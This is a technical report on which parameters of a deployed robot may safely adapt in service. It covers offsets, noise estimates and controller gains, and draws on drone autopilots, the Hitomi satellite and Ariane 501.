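# Restricting online learning in deployed robots: which parameters may adapt in service and which must stay frozen

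## What can change inside a robot after it is put into service?

Online learning means changing a robot's stored parameters from its own data while it is in service, after its makers have tested and released it. A parameter is any number the software stores and reuses, such as the radius of a wheel, the usual scatter of a sensor's readings, one of the millions of weights in a neural network, or the speed above which the robot must brake. Many of these numbers go out of date as tyres wear, gearboxes warm up and cameras get knocked. Correcting them keeps the robot accurate, but the makers' safety tests covered only one set of numbers, and every later change moves the robot away from what they tested.

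Engineers more often use offline learning, in which they collect data, train away from the working robot, test the result and then install a new version. A parameter is frozen when the running robot cannot change it and only an authorised, tested release can. Committing a value means storing it for use after the current run. A robot that works out the weight of a box, lifts the box and then discards the figure has adapted without committing anything. "Online" here does not mean connected to the internet. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a plan from the US aviation regulator, uses the terms "learned" and "learning" AI to avoid that confusion.

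The example throughout is an invented but ordinary warehouse robot with two driven wheels and one arm. It takes plastic boxes from shelves and carries them to a bench where people pack orders. People walk through its aisles all day.

### From the sensors to the motors

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists sensors, decision and control logic, communications and actuators as the usual parts of a robotic system. Most of the parameters at issue are in the decision and control logic, so this report divides that part into a state estimator, a policy and a low-level controller.

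The warehouse robot gets its data from encoders that measure how far its wheels and joints turn, a gyroscope that measures its rate of turn, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and a camera. These sensors report at different rates. The warehouse vehicles in *Online Joint Calibration of Steering Offset and Planar LiDAR Extrinsics* (Mishra, Dhar and colleagues, 2026), for example, have a lidar that scans ten times a second and encoders that report a hundred times a second. Many readings need a calibration offset, a correction for a constant or slowly changing error. A gyroscope at rest may read 0.05° per second instead of zero, an error that turns the computed heading by 3° a minute if uncorrected. The right correction drifts over minutes as the chip warms. The robot also needs a stored value for the camera's position relative to the arm. This value can stay correct for a year,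 but a collision with a shelf can make it wrong immediately.

The state estimator uses the readings to estimate the robot's position and motion. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position, compares the prediction with a measurement, and corrects it by a fraction of the difference. In one dimension that fraction is K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the noise estimate, the stored value for the sensor's variance. If the standard deviation is 3 cm for the prediction and 2 cm for the lidar, K is 9/13, or about 0.7. In front of shiny plastic film, the lidar's standard deviation might rise to 6 cm, and the right K would be 0.2. A filter still using the old R would shift its position estimate by more than two thirds of every false jump in the readings. The right noise estimate can therefore change within seconds, as the robot rounds a corner.

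The next component is the policy, the function that turns these estimates, often together with camera images, into action commands. In the arm experiments in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a neural network issues new joint speeds every 100 milliseconds. The network's weights do not need to change that fast, because the policy's match to its surroundings goes out of date over weeks, as new packaging arrives, or over months, as the gripper pads wear down.

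The low-level controller turns commands into motor torque, commonly about a thousand times a second. A simple version for one joint is

τ = K_p (q* − q) − K_d q̇ + g(m, q) + f(q̇).

Here q* is the commanded angle, q the measured angle and q̇ the joint's speed. The gains K_p and K_d set how hard the motor pulls towards the target and how strongly it damps the motion. The term g supports the arm and a payload of mass m against gravity, and f compensates for friction. The payload changes within the half second of a grasp, while friction changes over minutes with heat and over months with wear. A gain that worked well for a cold, empty arm may therefore work less well for a warm, loaded one.

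The actuators are the motors and gearboxes themselves. They store few numbers, but much of the physical change happens in them.

The safety monitor is a separate component alongside this chain that checks the robot against its safety thresholds for speed, force and separation distance, and can override the policy. Its checks must run within milliseconds. The thresholds normally change only when the site or its risk assessment changes, over months or years. However, a heavy load lengthens the braking distance, so the robot needs a larger separation distance while carrying it.

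### States, parameters and rules

"The robot changes" can mean three quite different things, and a single line of arithmetic separates them. Along a straight aisle the robot updates its position x by

x_new = x + r ω Δt, with ω = π(x),

where r is the wheel radius, ω the wheel's rate of turn and Δt the time step. The position x is a state. It changes a hundred times a second, and nobody calls that learning. The radius r is a parameter, and an error in it repeats at every step: one millimetre of wear on a 100 mm wheel puts the computed position half a metre out after 50 metres. If only one of two wheels half a metre apart has worn, the heading is about 11° out after 10 metres. The policy π is a rule. It decides where the robot goes at all.

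A wrong update to a neural network's weights is much harder to catch than a wrong update to a stored radius, which a technician can check with a caliper. An individual weight has no true value to measure, so engineers can only test the behaviour that all the weights produce together.

In working software, the line between state and parameter is blurry. Mishra and colleagues put seven quantities into one filter: three for the vehicle's position and heading, three for the position and angle of the lidar, and one for the steering offset (the angle by which the steering reads wrong when the wheels point straight ahead). The filter lets the last four change slightly at each step by adding a small random term, and an engineer controls how quickly they can change by choosing the size of that term. Ćaran, Milić and colleagues (2026), in *Observability Analysis and Online Calibration of Visual-Inertial-Wheel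 Odometry for 4WIS4WID Mobile Robots*, likewise estimate gyroscope offset and wheel dimensions in the same filter as position and velocity. All of these quantities are states mathematically, but how long an estimate lasts and whether the robot commits it matter more for safety.

A robot's policy includes its scaling, control rate and gripper convention as well as its weights, so freezing the weights alone does not freeze the policy. Many policies output a number z on a standard scale, and separate software converts it into a physical movement, a = q_low + z (q_high − q_low), where q_low and q_high are the limits of a range stored from the training data. In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) kept the outputs fixed and swapped in the range from a related dataset. When recorded demonstrations were replayed in a simulator, success fell from 28 of 28 to 2 of 28. The damage on a real arm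 might be smaller, because the replay had no live policy to correct errors.

### Why a robot that changes nothing gets worse

Freezing everything would keep the software exactly as tested. It would not keep the robot as tested.

A wheel's effective radius changes with tyre wear, load and pressure. Ćaran and colleagues drove a small four-wheeled robot with every radius initially set to 25.6 mm, and online calibration changed the values to 26.3, 26.3, 28.1 and 26.8 mm. Compared with keeping the original values fixed, calibration reduced the position error, measured against a motion-capture system, from 34 cm to 21 cm and the heading error from 3.0° to 1.6°. The increase of nearly 10% in one wheel is large, and the evidence for it is the improved trajectory rather than a direct measurement, so some of it may come from the calibration filter compensating for another error. In simulation, they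 also tested slightly wrong fixed values, with wheel radii off by 1%, wheel positions off by 1 cm, and similar errors in the sensor geometry. Five of 20 runs diverged, and the mean error over the shorter test interval was 21 metres, compared with 5 mm with calibration on.

Sensor positions and the steering zero can also shift. At the sites Mishra and colleagues describe, staff set the steering zero by eye, driving the vehicle back and forth with a game controller, and took the lidar's position from the design drawings. Vibration, a flexing mount or reassembly then shifts the real geometry. In three sets of runs, the filter found steering offsets of 1.25°, 0.41° and 2.92° in magnitude. Compensating for them reduced the typical path error from 14 to 9 cm, 9 to 7 cm and 7.1 to 5.9 cm, respectively. The largest offset gave the smallest gain. Floor conditions, wheel slip and controller tuning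 also affect path error, and a controller that keeps steering back to the path hides part of the fault. The fault becomes apparent when the lidar can't help, for instance in a bare corridor. On one autonomous run, dead reckoning from wheels and steering strayed 14 metres from the filter's estimate without the correction and 1.65 metres with it.

Temperature changes a robot's behaviour faster than wear does. *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (Bauer, Neher and colleagues, 2026) cites a position error of 0.441 mm from temperature changes in a standard industrial arm. An error of that size could spoil the fitting of a connector, though it wouldn't matter when lifting boxes off a shelf. The paper also cites a change of 40 to 60% in friction parameters over 50 kelvin. Standard arms have no temperature sensor in the gearbox, so the controller can't measure the cause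 directly. *Learning-based adaption of robotic friction models* (2023) explains that friction in the compact gears of many robot joints depends on load as well as temperature.

A change in payload can cause position errors even in a robot with no wear. Suppose the warehouse robot's shoulder has a gain K_p of 300 N·m per radian, and the arm picks up 3 kg at a reach of 0.8 m while the stored payload is zero. The gravity term is then about 24 N·m too small. With no other correction, the arm sags until the position error produces that much torque, at roughly 4.5°, which leaves the hand about 6 cm too low.

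A frozen policy suffers from distribution shift, a mismatch between the data it learned from and the data it now receives. The National Academies give robot grasping as an example, where success drops sharply after a change in the scene or the shape of the gripper. In *Handling change during operation*, Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues found that conservative fixed safety rules around a manufacturing robot protected the operator even in situations their analysis had missed, but the robot stopped often and lost time. They also found that the most dangerous situations occurred during and after emergency stops, when an arm might halt with a load in a space that a person could enter.

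### Why the weights usually stay fixed

Most learned policies do not keep learning after deployment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the norm "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it on deployment, and retrain it when performance has dropped far enough. Their examples include controlling stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors.

Josifovski and colleagues give the technical reasons, which concern reinforcement learning, a method that trains a policy by trial and reward. The optimisation is unstable, so a run of updates can ruin a policy that worked. Learning takes many trials, and a robot in service performs them at the speed of ordinary work. The data is biased because the robot records only the results of actions that its current policy selects. Improvement also requires trying actions with uncertain results, which is tolerable in a simulator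 but much less so beside a packing bench.

A safety claim covers a specific policy on a specific body under stated conditions, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), and better task performance after an update does not renew the claim. *SafeAdapt* (2026) states that updates made for performance often degrade safety on tasks the policy had already learned. Its experiments use small grid-world mazes, so they do not show how often this happens on real machines. In a physical test in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), an updated policy installed without the usual verification completed four of 20 held-out trials, while the frozen policy completed eight of 20. This suggests that an update can do harm, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

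Behdin and colleagues reply that freezing only postpones the problem, since hardware ages and surroundings change whatever the release schedule. That seems right as far as it goes, but the two deployed systems they cite as successes suggest code to programmers and match drivers with passengers. Neither system controls a robot arm, and a bad suggestion or match means an extra keystroke or a longer wait.

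Some robots now receive learned updates while in service. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, pooled the experience of 16 two-armed robots, used it to update one shared policy centrally, and sent the policy back to the fleet, reaching an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a similar method with 96 robots and raised success at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. These systems are not clearly offline or online learning, because training happens away from the individual robot but new weights arrive while the work continues. Their main results are task success rates, which don't measure how the arm behaves when a person reaches into its workspace.

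### Ten numbers in the warehouse robot

The values below are invented but plausible in size. The numbers are listed in the order that data flows, not by whether they should be free to change.

| Parameter | Stored value | How quickly the right value moves |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel radius | 100 mm | Months, with tyre wear; at once under a heavy load |
| Gyroscope offset | 0.05° per second | Minutes, as the chip warms |
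| Camera-to-arm position | 420 mm forward, 85 mm up | Hardly at all, until a knock or a repair |
| Lidar noise | 20 mm standard deviation | Seconds, from one surface to another |
| Policy weights | 50 million numbers | Weeks or months, as goods and gripper change |
| Payload mass | 0 kg empty, up to 5 kg | Half a second, at each grasp |
| Joint friction | 4 N·m at the shoulder | Minutes with heat, months with wear |
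| Controller gains | K_p of 300 N·m per radian at the shoulder | Seconds with payload, months with wear |
| Speed limit | 1.0 m/s near people | When the site or its risk assessment changes |
| Protective distance | 1.2 m to the nearest person | When the risk assessment changes; in principle with every load |

The entries depend on one another. Suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 0.6 m/s² with a heavy load on its deck. From 1.0 m/s, it needs 1.03 metres to stop, which is within the protective distance of 1.2 metres. If a faulty calibration then reduces the stored wheel radius from 100 to 90 mm, and the safety monitor uses that radius to compute speed, it will register 1.0 m/s when the robot is moving at 1.11 m/s. The stopping distance is then 1.25 metres, which exceeds the protective distance even though neither safety threshold has changed.

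## When is it safe to let calibration offsets and noise estimates adapt?

A calibration offset can usually adapt in service without much risk if it meets five conditions. It must represent a physical quantity that a technician could in principle measure, and the robot's current motion must provide enough information to estimate it. It must change slowly, and the software must limit how large it can become. It must also be possible to check the offset against a source that was not used in the learning. Noise estimates need the same conditions and tighter limits, because a noise estimate determines how much every later reading, including those from a broken sensor, changes the position estimate. Most practical experience comes from drones, and two of the most instructive failures involved a satellite and a rocket.

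### How a filter learns an offset

The warehouse robot's gyroscope reads 0.05° per second when the robot is at rest. Nothing on the robot measures this error directly, but a Kalman filter can estimate it. The filter tracks the offset b as an extra state alongside the heading θ and corrects both whenever it receives an outside measurement of heading, here from matching a lidar scan to a map. Each cycle has four steps.

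1. The filter predicts the new heading by adding the corrected turn rate, θ ← θ + (ω − b)Δt, where ω is the gyroscope reading. It carries b forward unchanged.
2. It updates three numbers that describe its uncertainty: the variance of the heading (P_θθ), the variance of the offset (P_bb) and the covariance between them (P_θb). An offset that is too low makes the heading too high, and the effect grows with time, so the covariance becomes more negative the longer the robot runs on the gyroscope alone.
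3. It computes the innovation, which is the measurement minus the prediction: ν = z − θ.
4. It corrects both states in proportion to the innovation. The heading changes by K_θ ν and the offset by K_b ν, with K_θ = P_θθ / (P_θθ + R) and K_b = P_θb / (P_θθ + R).

Suppose the robot starts at a heading of exactly 0° and stands still for 10 seconds. Its stored gyroscope offset is zero, but the true offset is 0.05° per second, so the predicted heading drifts to 0.5°. The stored offset has a standard deviation of 0.1° per second, so P_bb is 0.01. If we ignore random gyroscope noise, P_θθ grows to 10² × 0.01 = 1 over the 10 seconds, and P_θb reaches −0.1. The lidar then measures a heading of 0° with a standard deviation of 1°, so R is 1 and the innovation is −0.5°. K_θ is therefore 0.5 and K_b is −0.05. This one measurement moves the estimated heading back to 0.25° and raises the stored offset to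 0.025° per second, half its true value.

The filter makes the same correction for a given innovation, whatever caused it. Suppose the stored offset had been correct, but someone had moved a rack so that the lidar heading was 2° wrong. The filter would have changed the offset by 0.1° per second, twice the error it was meant to remove. If the robot then drove into an aisle where the lidar could not supply a heading, the computed heading would drift by 6° a minute.

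PX4, an open-source autopilot used mainly on drones, runs a larger version of this calculation. Nine of its filter's 24 states are sensor offsets, three each for the gyroscope, the accelerometer and the magnetometer (an electronic compass).

### What a wrong noise estimate does

For a single quantity, the gain is again K = P / (P + R). For the robot's position along an aisle, with P = 0.01 m² and R = 0.04 m² (standard deviations of 10 and 20 cm), K is 0.2. If an online estimator lowers R to 0.01 m², K rises to 0.5, and a false innovation of 1 m moves the position estimate by 0.5 m instead of 0.2 m.

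Most filters also have an innovation gate, which discards a reading if its innovation exceeds a set number of standard deviations. PX4's *Parameter Reference* gives default gates of five standard deviations for satellite position and three for the magnetometer. The standard deviation here is √(P + R), so lowering R narrows the gate. With a gate of five, the filter accepts innovations up to 1.12 m when R is 0.04, but only up to 0.71 m when R is 0.01, so at the lower R it discards the false 1 m reading. However, lowering R still increases the largest jump that one accepted reading can cause, from 0.22 to 0.35 m. A narrow gate also discards correct readings once the estimate has gone wrong.

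Setting R too high also causes problems. At R = 1 m², the gain falls to about 0.01 and the gate widens to 5 m. A reading that is wrong by 3 m then passes the gate and moves the estimate by only 3 cm, which nobody reading a log would notice. More such readings may follow ten times a second.

### Estimating the noise from the innovations

In a well-tuned filter, the innovations ν (measurement minus prediction) have variance P + R, where P is the variance of the predicted measurement and R is the variance of the sensor noise. Innovation-based noise estimation averages ν² over the last N readings to get C, then sets R = C − P. If C is 0.05 and P is 0.01, R is 0.04.

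Now suppose the robot spends five seconds beside a plain wall, where the lidar works well, and C falls to 0.02. The estimator cuts R to 0.01, which may be right for the wall. Then the robot rounds a corner and the lidar scans shiny plastic film. The filter keeps using the gain that suited the wall until enough bad readings have entered the average.

A shorter average reacts sooner but is less accurate. For N independent readings, the typical relative error in C is √(2/N). Fifty readings, or five seconds of lidar, give an error of 20%, which puts R at 0.04 ± 0.01. Ten readings give an error of 45%, and R could easily come out anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06. When the true R is small, the subtraction can produce a negative variance, so the software needs a floor on R however long the average is.

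The harder problem is that nobody measures P either. It depends on the process noise Q, the variance that the filter adds at each prediction to cover movement its model misses, such as wheel slip. For one quantity that wanders at random, P settles at the value where P² / (P + R) = Q. Two opposite situations can then produce innovations of exactly the same size (variances in m²):

| Situation | Q | R | P | Innovation variance | Correct gain |
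|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little slip, noisy lidar | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Much slip, precise lidar | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

An estimator that looks only at the size of the innovations cannot choose between a gain of 0.2 and a gain of 0.8.

The order of the readings helps separate sensor noise from wheel slip. A random sensor error affects only one reading, whereas a slip changes the robot's position and so affects every later reading. Once the predicted motion is subtracted, the differences between successive readings have variance Q + 2R, where Q is the variance of the motion noise and R is the variance of the sensor noise. Neighbouring differences have covariance −R. A long enough record therefore allows R to be estimated from the covariance, and then Q from the variance.

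This method is fragile on a working robot because it requires conditions to stay the same for hundreds of readings and the sensor's errors to be independent of one another. Lidar errors in front of plastic film can last for seconds. The estimator treats these errors as real movement, so it raises Q and lowers R, which increases the gain when the lidar is least accurate.

Learning an offset and a noise estimate from the same innovations also slows the correction of a wrong offset. The wrong offset makes the innovations larger, and the noise estimator counts the increase as sensor noise and raises R. A higher R lowers the filter's gain, so each update corrects less of the offset error.

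A cautious design fixes Q from offline tests and lets R move only between a floor and a ceiling. PX4 has such a floor for positions from an external camera system. The camera system sends a variance with each position, and by default the autopilot uses the larger of that variance and a stored minimum. The default minimum for position is a standard deviation of 0.1 m, or a variance of 0.01 m², which would still permit the gain of 0.5 in the aisle example. A floor like this guards against reported variances that are far too low, but each site would need its own value, especially if the noise estimate is also used to set a protective distance around people.

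### Motion that reveals an offset

A quantity is observable if different values of it would produce different readings during the robot's current motion. For example, suppose the Earth's horizontal field is 0.20 gauss and a magnet in one of the motors adds 0.05 gauss along the robot's forward axis. When the robot faces north, the compass's forward sensor reads 0.25 gauss. An Earth field of 0.25 gauss with no offset would give the same reading, so the offset can't be determined while the robot keeps facing north, however long it waits. After a half turn, the sensor reads −0.15 gauss. The turn reverses the sign of the Earth's contribution but not the magnet's, so the average of the two readings, 0.05 gauss, is the offset.

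PX4's guide describes magnetometer offsets as observable only while the drone is rotating. When a wheeled robot turns on a flat floor, the two horizontal offsets become observable, but the vertical reading never changes, so the software can't learn the vertical offset unless it takes the Earth's field from a map. A gyroscope offset is easiest to learn at rest, when the true turn rate is zero. A wheel radius is observable only while the robot drives and something else measures the distance. If the filter keeps updating an offset that the motion does not reveal, the offset can drift with noise and small model errors.

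Lack of motion is also the main reason PX4 leaves most compass calibration offline. In a thread on the project's forum, *High mag accuracy possible?*, one contributor explains that the autopilot learns simple offsets in flight but does not learn the sensor's mounting angle or the distortion caused by nearby iron. To calibrate those, a person has to turn the drone through many orientations on the ground, because a hover provides too little rotation. Interference from the motors also changes with throttle, and extra states could diverge without the right motion and destabilise the heading.

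In another thread, *Magnetometer Calibration*, a user proposed learning the distortion in flight as well, because payloads, wiring and mounts all change after the ground calibration. A reply pointed out that this requires much more varied rotation than a typical flight provides. The user answered that moderate rotation over a longer period might be enough if updates had to pass a confidence check, but called this a guess and gave no flight data. ArduPilot, the other large open-source autopilot, can reportedly calibrate in flight with enough manoeuvring, but this does not help a warehouse robot, which never rolls or pitches.

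Even with suitable motion, an estimate needs time to settle. One participant in the accuracy thread built a separate filter to learn the compass's misalignment from satellite heading. In the few logs available, the estimate wandered for the first 30 to 120 seconds before settling, so a value saved after 20 seconds could have been far off.

### Limits on size and speed

PX4's default settings limit the learned accelerometer offset to ±0.4 m/s² and the gyroscope offset to ±0.15 radians per second. The autopilot suspends accelerometer-offset learning whenever the measured acceleration exceeds 25 m/s², about two and a half times gravity, or the turn rate exceeds 3 radians per second. During violent motion, a sensor's scale errors and non-linearity grow, and the filter would wrongly record them as an offset. The software also keeps the recent peak, which decays with a time constant of half a second,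 so learning does not restart between jolts. Engineers can switch off learning for each sensor separately.

These limits stop an offset from growing indefinitely, but they are wide. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.4 m/s² produces a position error of 20 m in 10 seconds. The gyroscope limit is 8.6° per second, more than 170 times the offset in the warehouse robot. Such wide limits may be reasonable for software that must run on hundreds of different drones with cheap sensors. For one known robot, the makers could set the limit at, say, ±0.2° per second and allow learning only after both wheel encoders have shown no movement for two seconds.

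A small process noise makes an offset change slowly, because the filter then needs a long run of consistent innovations to move it far. Online learning may also have less change to track if some of it is calibrated separately. PX4's *Thermal Calibration and Compensation* describes a procedure that calibrates the effect of temperature on each sensor's offset, after which the autopilot compensates using the stored result.

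An offset above a certain size is better treated as a fault. The PX4 guide advises users to check whether a gyroscope's offset shifts by more than 3° per second as it warms up from cold, and to replace or insulate the sensor if it does.

### When to store what the robot has learned

PX4 estimates magnetometer offsets throughout a flight but saves them only on disarming, when the motors are switched off, according to contributors to the accuracy thread. A bad estimate can still spoil the current flight, but the delay gives it time to settle before it can become the starting value for another. Because the estimate may still be wrong at disarming, PX4's internal messages include the variance and limit of each learned offset, with separate flags for whether the estimate is valid and whether it is stable enough to use for calibration. Older versions also moved the stored value only part of the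 way towards the learned one, by a fraction that depended on the variance.

Manufacturers can store a factory calibration in permanent memory. PX4's *IMU/Compass Factory Calibration* explains that users can then always return to settings that are safe for flying.

According to ArduPilot's *Sensor Calibration*, the autopilot will not start an ordinary calibration while the vehicle is armed. It reports a successful compass fit separately from a saved one, and an operator has to accept the result before it is saved, unless someone has requested automatic saving.

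ArduPilot can learn compass offsets in flight, but *Advanced Compass Setup* describes this option as "for advanced users and not recommended". The pilot takes off and makes some turns with a good satellite signal, and the software learns the offsets, saves them and switches the learning off. Until the learning finishes, pilots should not use modes that hold or follow a position, because an inaccurate heading can make the vehicle circle or fly away. ArduPilot advises against the option mainly because it now has a calibration method for vehicles too large to turn by hand.

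*Report on using COMPASS_LEARN=3 (In-Flight Learning)* describes one user's trial of the option. Learning took three or four minutes and set the vertical offset outside the published range, which ends at 400. A tool that works from flight logs had already suggested about 500 for the same drone. The agreement between the two methods may mean that the range is too narrow for this drone, or that both methods absorbed the same magnetic interference. ArduPilot treats offsets above 600 as a likely sign of interference. A single report can't show how often this happens, but the learning routine evidently did not enforce the published range. A limit that only triggers a warning on an operator's screen does not keep learned offsets within it.

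### How calibration can hide a fault

An adaptive offset brings a sensor into agreement with a reference. If the sensor is slowly failing, the offset grows to compensate and the robot keeps working well, so a technician who checks only performance will find nothing wrong. The warehouse robot's gyroscope offset might rise by 0.01° per second every week as the chip deteriorates. The innovations would stay small throughout, and the first visible symptom might be a wrong turn in an aisle where the lidar could not help. Maintenance staff therefore need to see the learned value and its trend, with an alarm set well inside the hard limit. Learned values that represent physical quantities are easier to check, because someone can measure the wheel when online calibration increases its estimated size by nearly 10%, as happened on the small four-wheeled robot described earlier.

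A false reference is more dangerous, because adapting to it can corrupt the sensor that might have revealed the error. PX4 corrects its barometer for changes in air pressure by learning an offset from satellite height, which it treats as free of drift. Suppose an attacker transmits false satellite signals that raise the apparent height by 5 cm a second. Each innovation is small, but after ten minutes the satellite height is 30 m wrong. The barometer's offset may have absorbed most of that error, so that the two sources agree. This scenario follows from the design and is not a recorded accident, and other checks might catch it, such as a spoofing warning from the receiver. However, the autopilot's checks on satellite drift run only while the vehicle is stationary on the ground. At start-up, the autopilot has no earlier position to compare with and, according to the guide, cannot detect faulty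 satellite data.

Running several filters gives some protection against faulty sensor data. With two inertial units and two magnetometers, PX4 can run four filters, one for each combination, and select the one whose data are most consistent. A sudden change in one gyroscope's offset then appears as a difference between the filters' estimates. With a single filter, the autopilot can switch sensors when data stop arriving, but it has no protection against data that are badly wrong. The four filters still share a satellite receiver, so a false satellite position can corrupt all four estimates.

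The software on the Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi rejected correct data from an independent sensor. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) from JAXA, Japan's space agency, reconstructs the events of 26 March 2016 from telemetry and simulation. Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes and used a Kalman filter to correct their offset with data from a star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns. After each turn towards a new target, the software reset the filter with a high gain so that the estimate would settle quickly and leave more time for observation. Each time, the offset estimate briefly jumped to a large value before star-tracker data brought it down.

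On that morning the star tracker dropped out just after the reset, and the offset estimate stayed at 21.7° per hour. The control system therefore computed that the stationary satellite was rotating, and it set the satellite spinning by using the reaction wheels to compensate. The star tracker came back within about four minutes. At 21.7° per hour, an error of 1° builds up in less than three minutes, so the star tracker's correct attitude already differed from the filter's by more than 1°, and the software ignored it, as programmed. A sun sensor could have exposed the mistake, but the software did not use it to determine attitude. Hours later the satellite entered a safe mode, in which thrusters with wrong control settings spun it faster until parts broke off. The calibration error alone would probably not have destroyed it.

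Only a very tight limit on the size of the offset could have helped, since 21.7° per hour is just 0.006° per second, less than a thousandth of PX4's default. The rule for disagreements mattered more. JAXA gives sensible reasons for it: star trackers produce occasional noisy readings, the gyroscopes were fairly accurate on their own, and staff on the ground could step in. However, occasional noise doesn't explain a disagreement that lasts for hours.

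Defaulting to the outside sensor after a timeout can also be dangerous. In its default mode, PX4 resets its position estimate to the satellite-navigation position after a long disagreement if it has no other source of position. That rule would suit a case like Hitomi's, but if the satellite data are false, it moves the estimate to the false position, which the guide calls potentially dangerous. With only two sources, software often cannot determine which one is wrong, but a third source can resolve the disagreement. Unlike a drone or a spacecraft, a warehouse robot can also stop and wait for a person.

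### Calibration that runs at the wrong time: Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the inquiry board's report (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a calibration function that was still running after lift-off. The function aligned the rocket's inertial platform, the unit of gyroscopes and accelerometers that measures its motion. It assumed that the rocket was standing at a fixed, known position, so any movement in the readings had to come from the sensors. That assumption is false in flight, and the software treats real movements as "sensor offsets", in the report's words.

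The function continued for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. Operators had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the function and built up horizontal speed much faster, so an internal value, the horizontal bias, became too large for the 16-bit integer into which the software converted it. The conversion had no protection against overflow, and the computer shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed in the same way at most 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

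The rocket was lost because a useless calculation overflowed and the system was designed to shut down on any error. The wrong bias did not steer the rocket directly. A range check on the number that overflowed would have prevented this particular loss. Even so, the first item in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, and to run no software function in flight unless the flight needs it. The board also asked engineers to identify every hidden assumption in the code about the values that equipment supplies.

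The warehouse robot's gyroscope calibration similarly assumes that stationary wheels mean a stationary robot. Suppose a worker drags the robot round by hand at 10° per second with its brakes on. The encoders show no movement, so the routine would treat the whole turn as an offset. A second condition, that successive lidar scans must also match, would keep the routine from starting, and the ±0.2° limit would reject the value if the routine ran anyway.

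## What happens when controller gains adapt in service?

Adapting a controller gain can keep an arm accurate as its load changes, but it can also make a stable arm shake. Adapting a gain is riskier than adapting a calibration offset, partly because a gain, unlike a wheel radius, has no true value to check it against. The best proportional gain (K_p) for a shoulder joint depends on the payload, the friction, the stiffness of the gearbox and the delays in the electronics. The gain also acts inside a feedback loop that runs about a thousand times a second, so a bad value can do damage well before anyone reads the logs. Most of the evidence comes from aircraft. Engineers developed adaptive control for them in the 1950s because fixed gains worked for only part of the range of speeds and altitudes.

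### Copying a reference model

Model-reference adaptive control compares the machine with a simulated ideal and adjusts the gains until the two match. Suppose the speed v of the warehouse robot's shoulder joint follows v̇ = a v + u, where u is the scaled motor command and a is an unknown number that depends on friction. The designer wants the joint to behave like a reference model, v̇_m = −4v_m + 4r, which covers 86% of the gap to a new commanded speed r in half a second. The controller applies u = −θv + 4r. With θ = a + 4 the joint would match the model exactly, but nobody knows a. The software therefore runs the model alongside the joint, computes the tracking error e = v − v_m, and changes the gain by

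θ̇ = γ e v,

where γ is the adaptation rate. If the joint turns at 1 radian per second when the model calls for 0.9, and γ is 2, the damping gain θ rises by 0.2 per second.

An early version, the "MIT rule" of 1958, simply moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared error. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, recount that it could go unstable, especially with a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. Engineers then began to derive their laws from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like stored energy and must never increase. For the shoulder joint, with θ* = a + 4, it is

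V = e²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ).

The tracking error obeys ė = −4e − (θ − θ*)v. Differentiating V gives two terms in (θ − θ*)ev with opposite signs, which cancel and leave V̇ = −4e². V therefore never increases, so the tracking error e and the parameter error θ − θ* stay bounded, and e converges to zero.

This proof has two gaps. It assumes the joint's equation is complete, with no delay, disturbance or flexible gearbox. Also, V̇ contains no term that shrinks the error in θ, so the joint can follow the model perfectly with the wrong gain.

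### Motion that reveals the right gain

Suppose the controller compensates for shoulder friction with a constant θ₁ and a term θ₂v that grows with speed, and the true values of θ₁ and θ₂ are 1 and 3. If the arm always moves at 1 radian per second, the friction is 4 N·m, and the estimates θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 0 fit perfectly. With no tracking error, the adaptation law doesn't change them. When the arm first moves at 3 radians per second, the friction is 10 N·m, but the controller still supplies 4 N·m.

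The condition that rules this out is persistent excitation. A vector of signals φ, here (1, v), is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI

over every window from t to t + T. In other words, every combination of the parameters must affect the signals at some point in every window. At a constant 1 radian per second the smaller eigenvalue of the matrix on the left is zero, because raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount changes nothing. If the arm spends half of each second at 1 radian per second and half at 3, that eigenvalue becomes 0.17 for a one-second window. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) gives the classical result that, under this condition, the standard law brings the parameters to their true values.

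An arm that lifts similar boxes from similar shelves may never move in enough different ways for its controller to estimate the parameters accurately. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this dilemma to Feldbaum's 1960 idea of dual control, in which a controller must probe the machine to learn about it but also be cautious to keep it stable. Extra probing would improve the estimates, but few sites would accept an arm making unneeded movements beside a packing bench.

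### Drift and bursting

The same kind of law can adjust a constant torque θ that supports the load. Suppose the arm parks with its brake on, 0.01 radians (0.6°) away from the commanded angle, and the controller updates the torque by θ̇ = γe, where e is now the error in angle. The motor cannot overcome the brake, so the error stays at 0.01. With γ = 1, the stored torque rises by 0.01 N·m per second, or 36 N·m in an hour. That is about one and a half times the torque needed to hold a 3 kg box at a reach of 0.8 m, so the arm jumps when the brake releases. A sensible design would pause the learning while the brake is on, but an arm resting against a shelf has the same constant error and no brake signal to trigger the pause.

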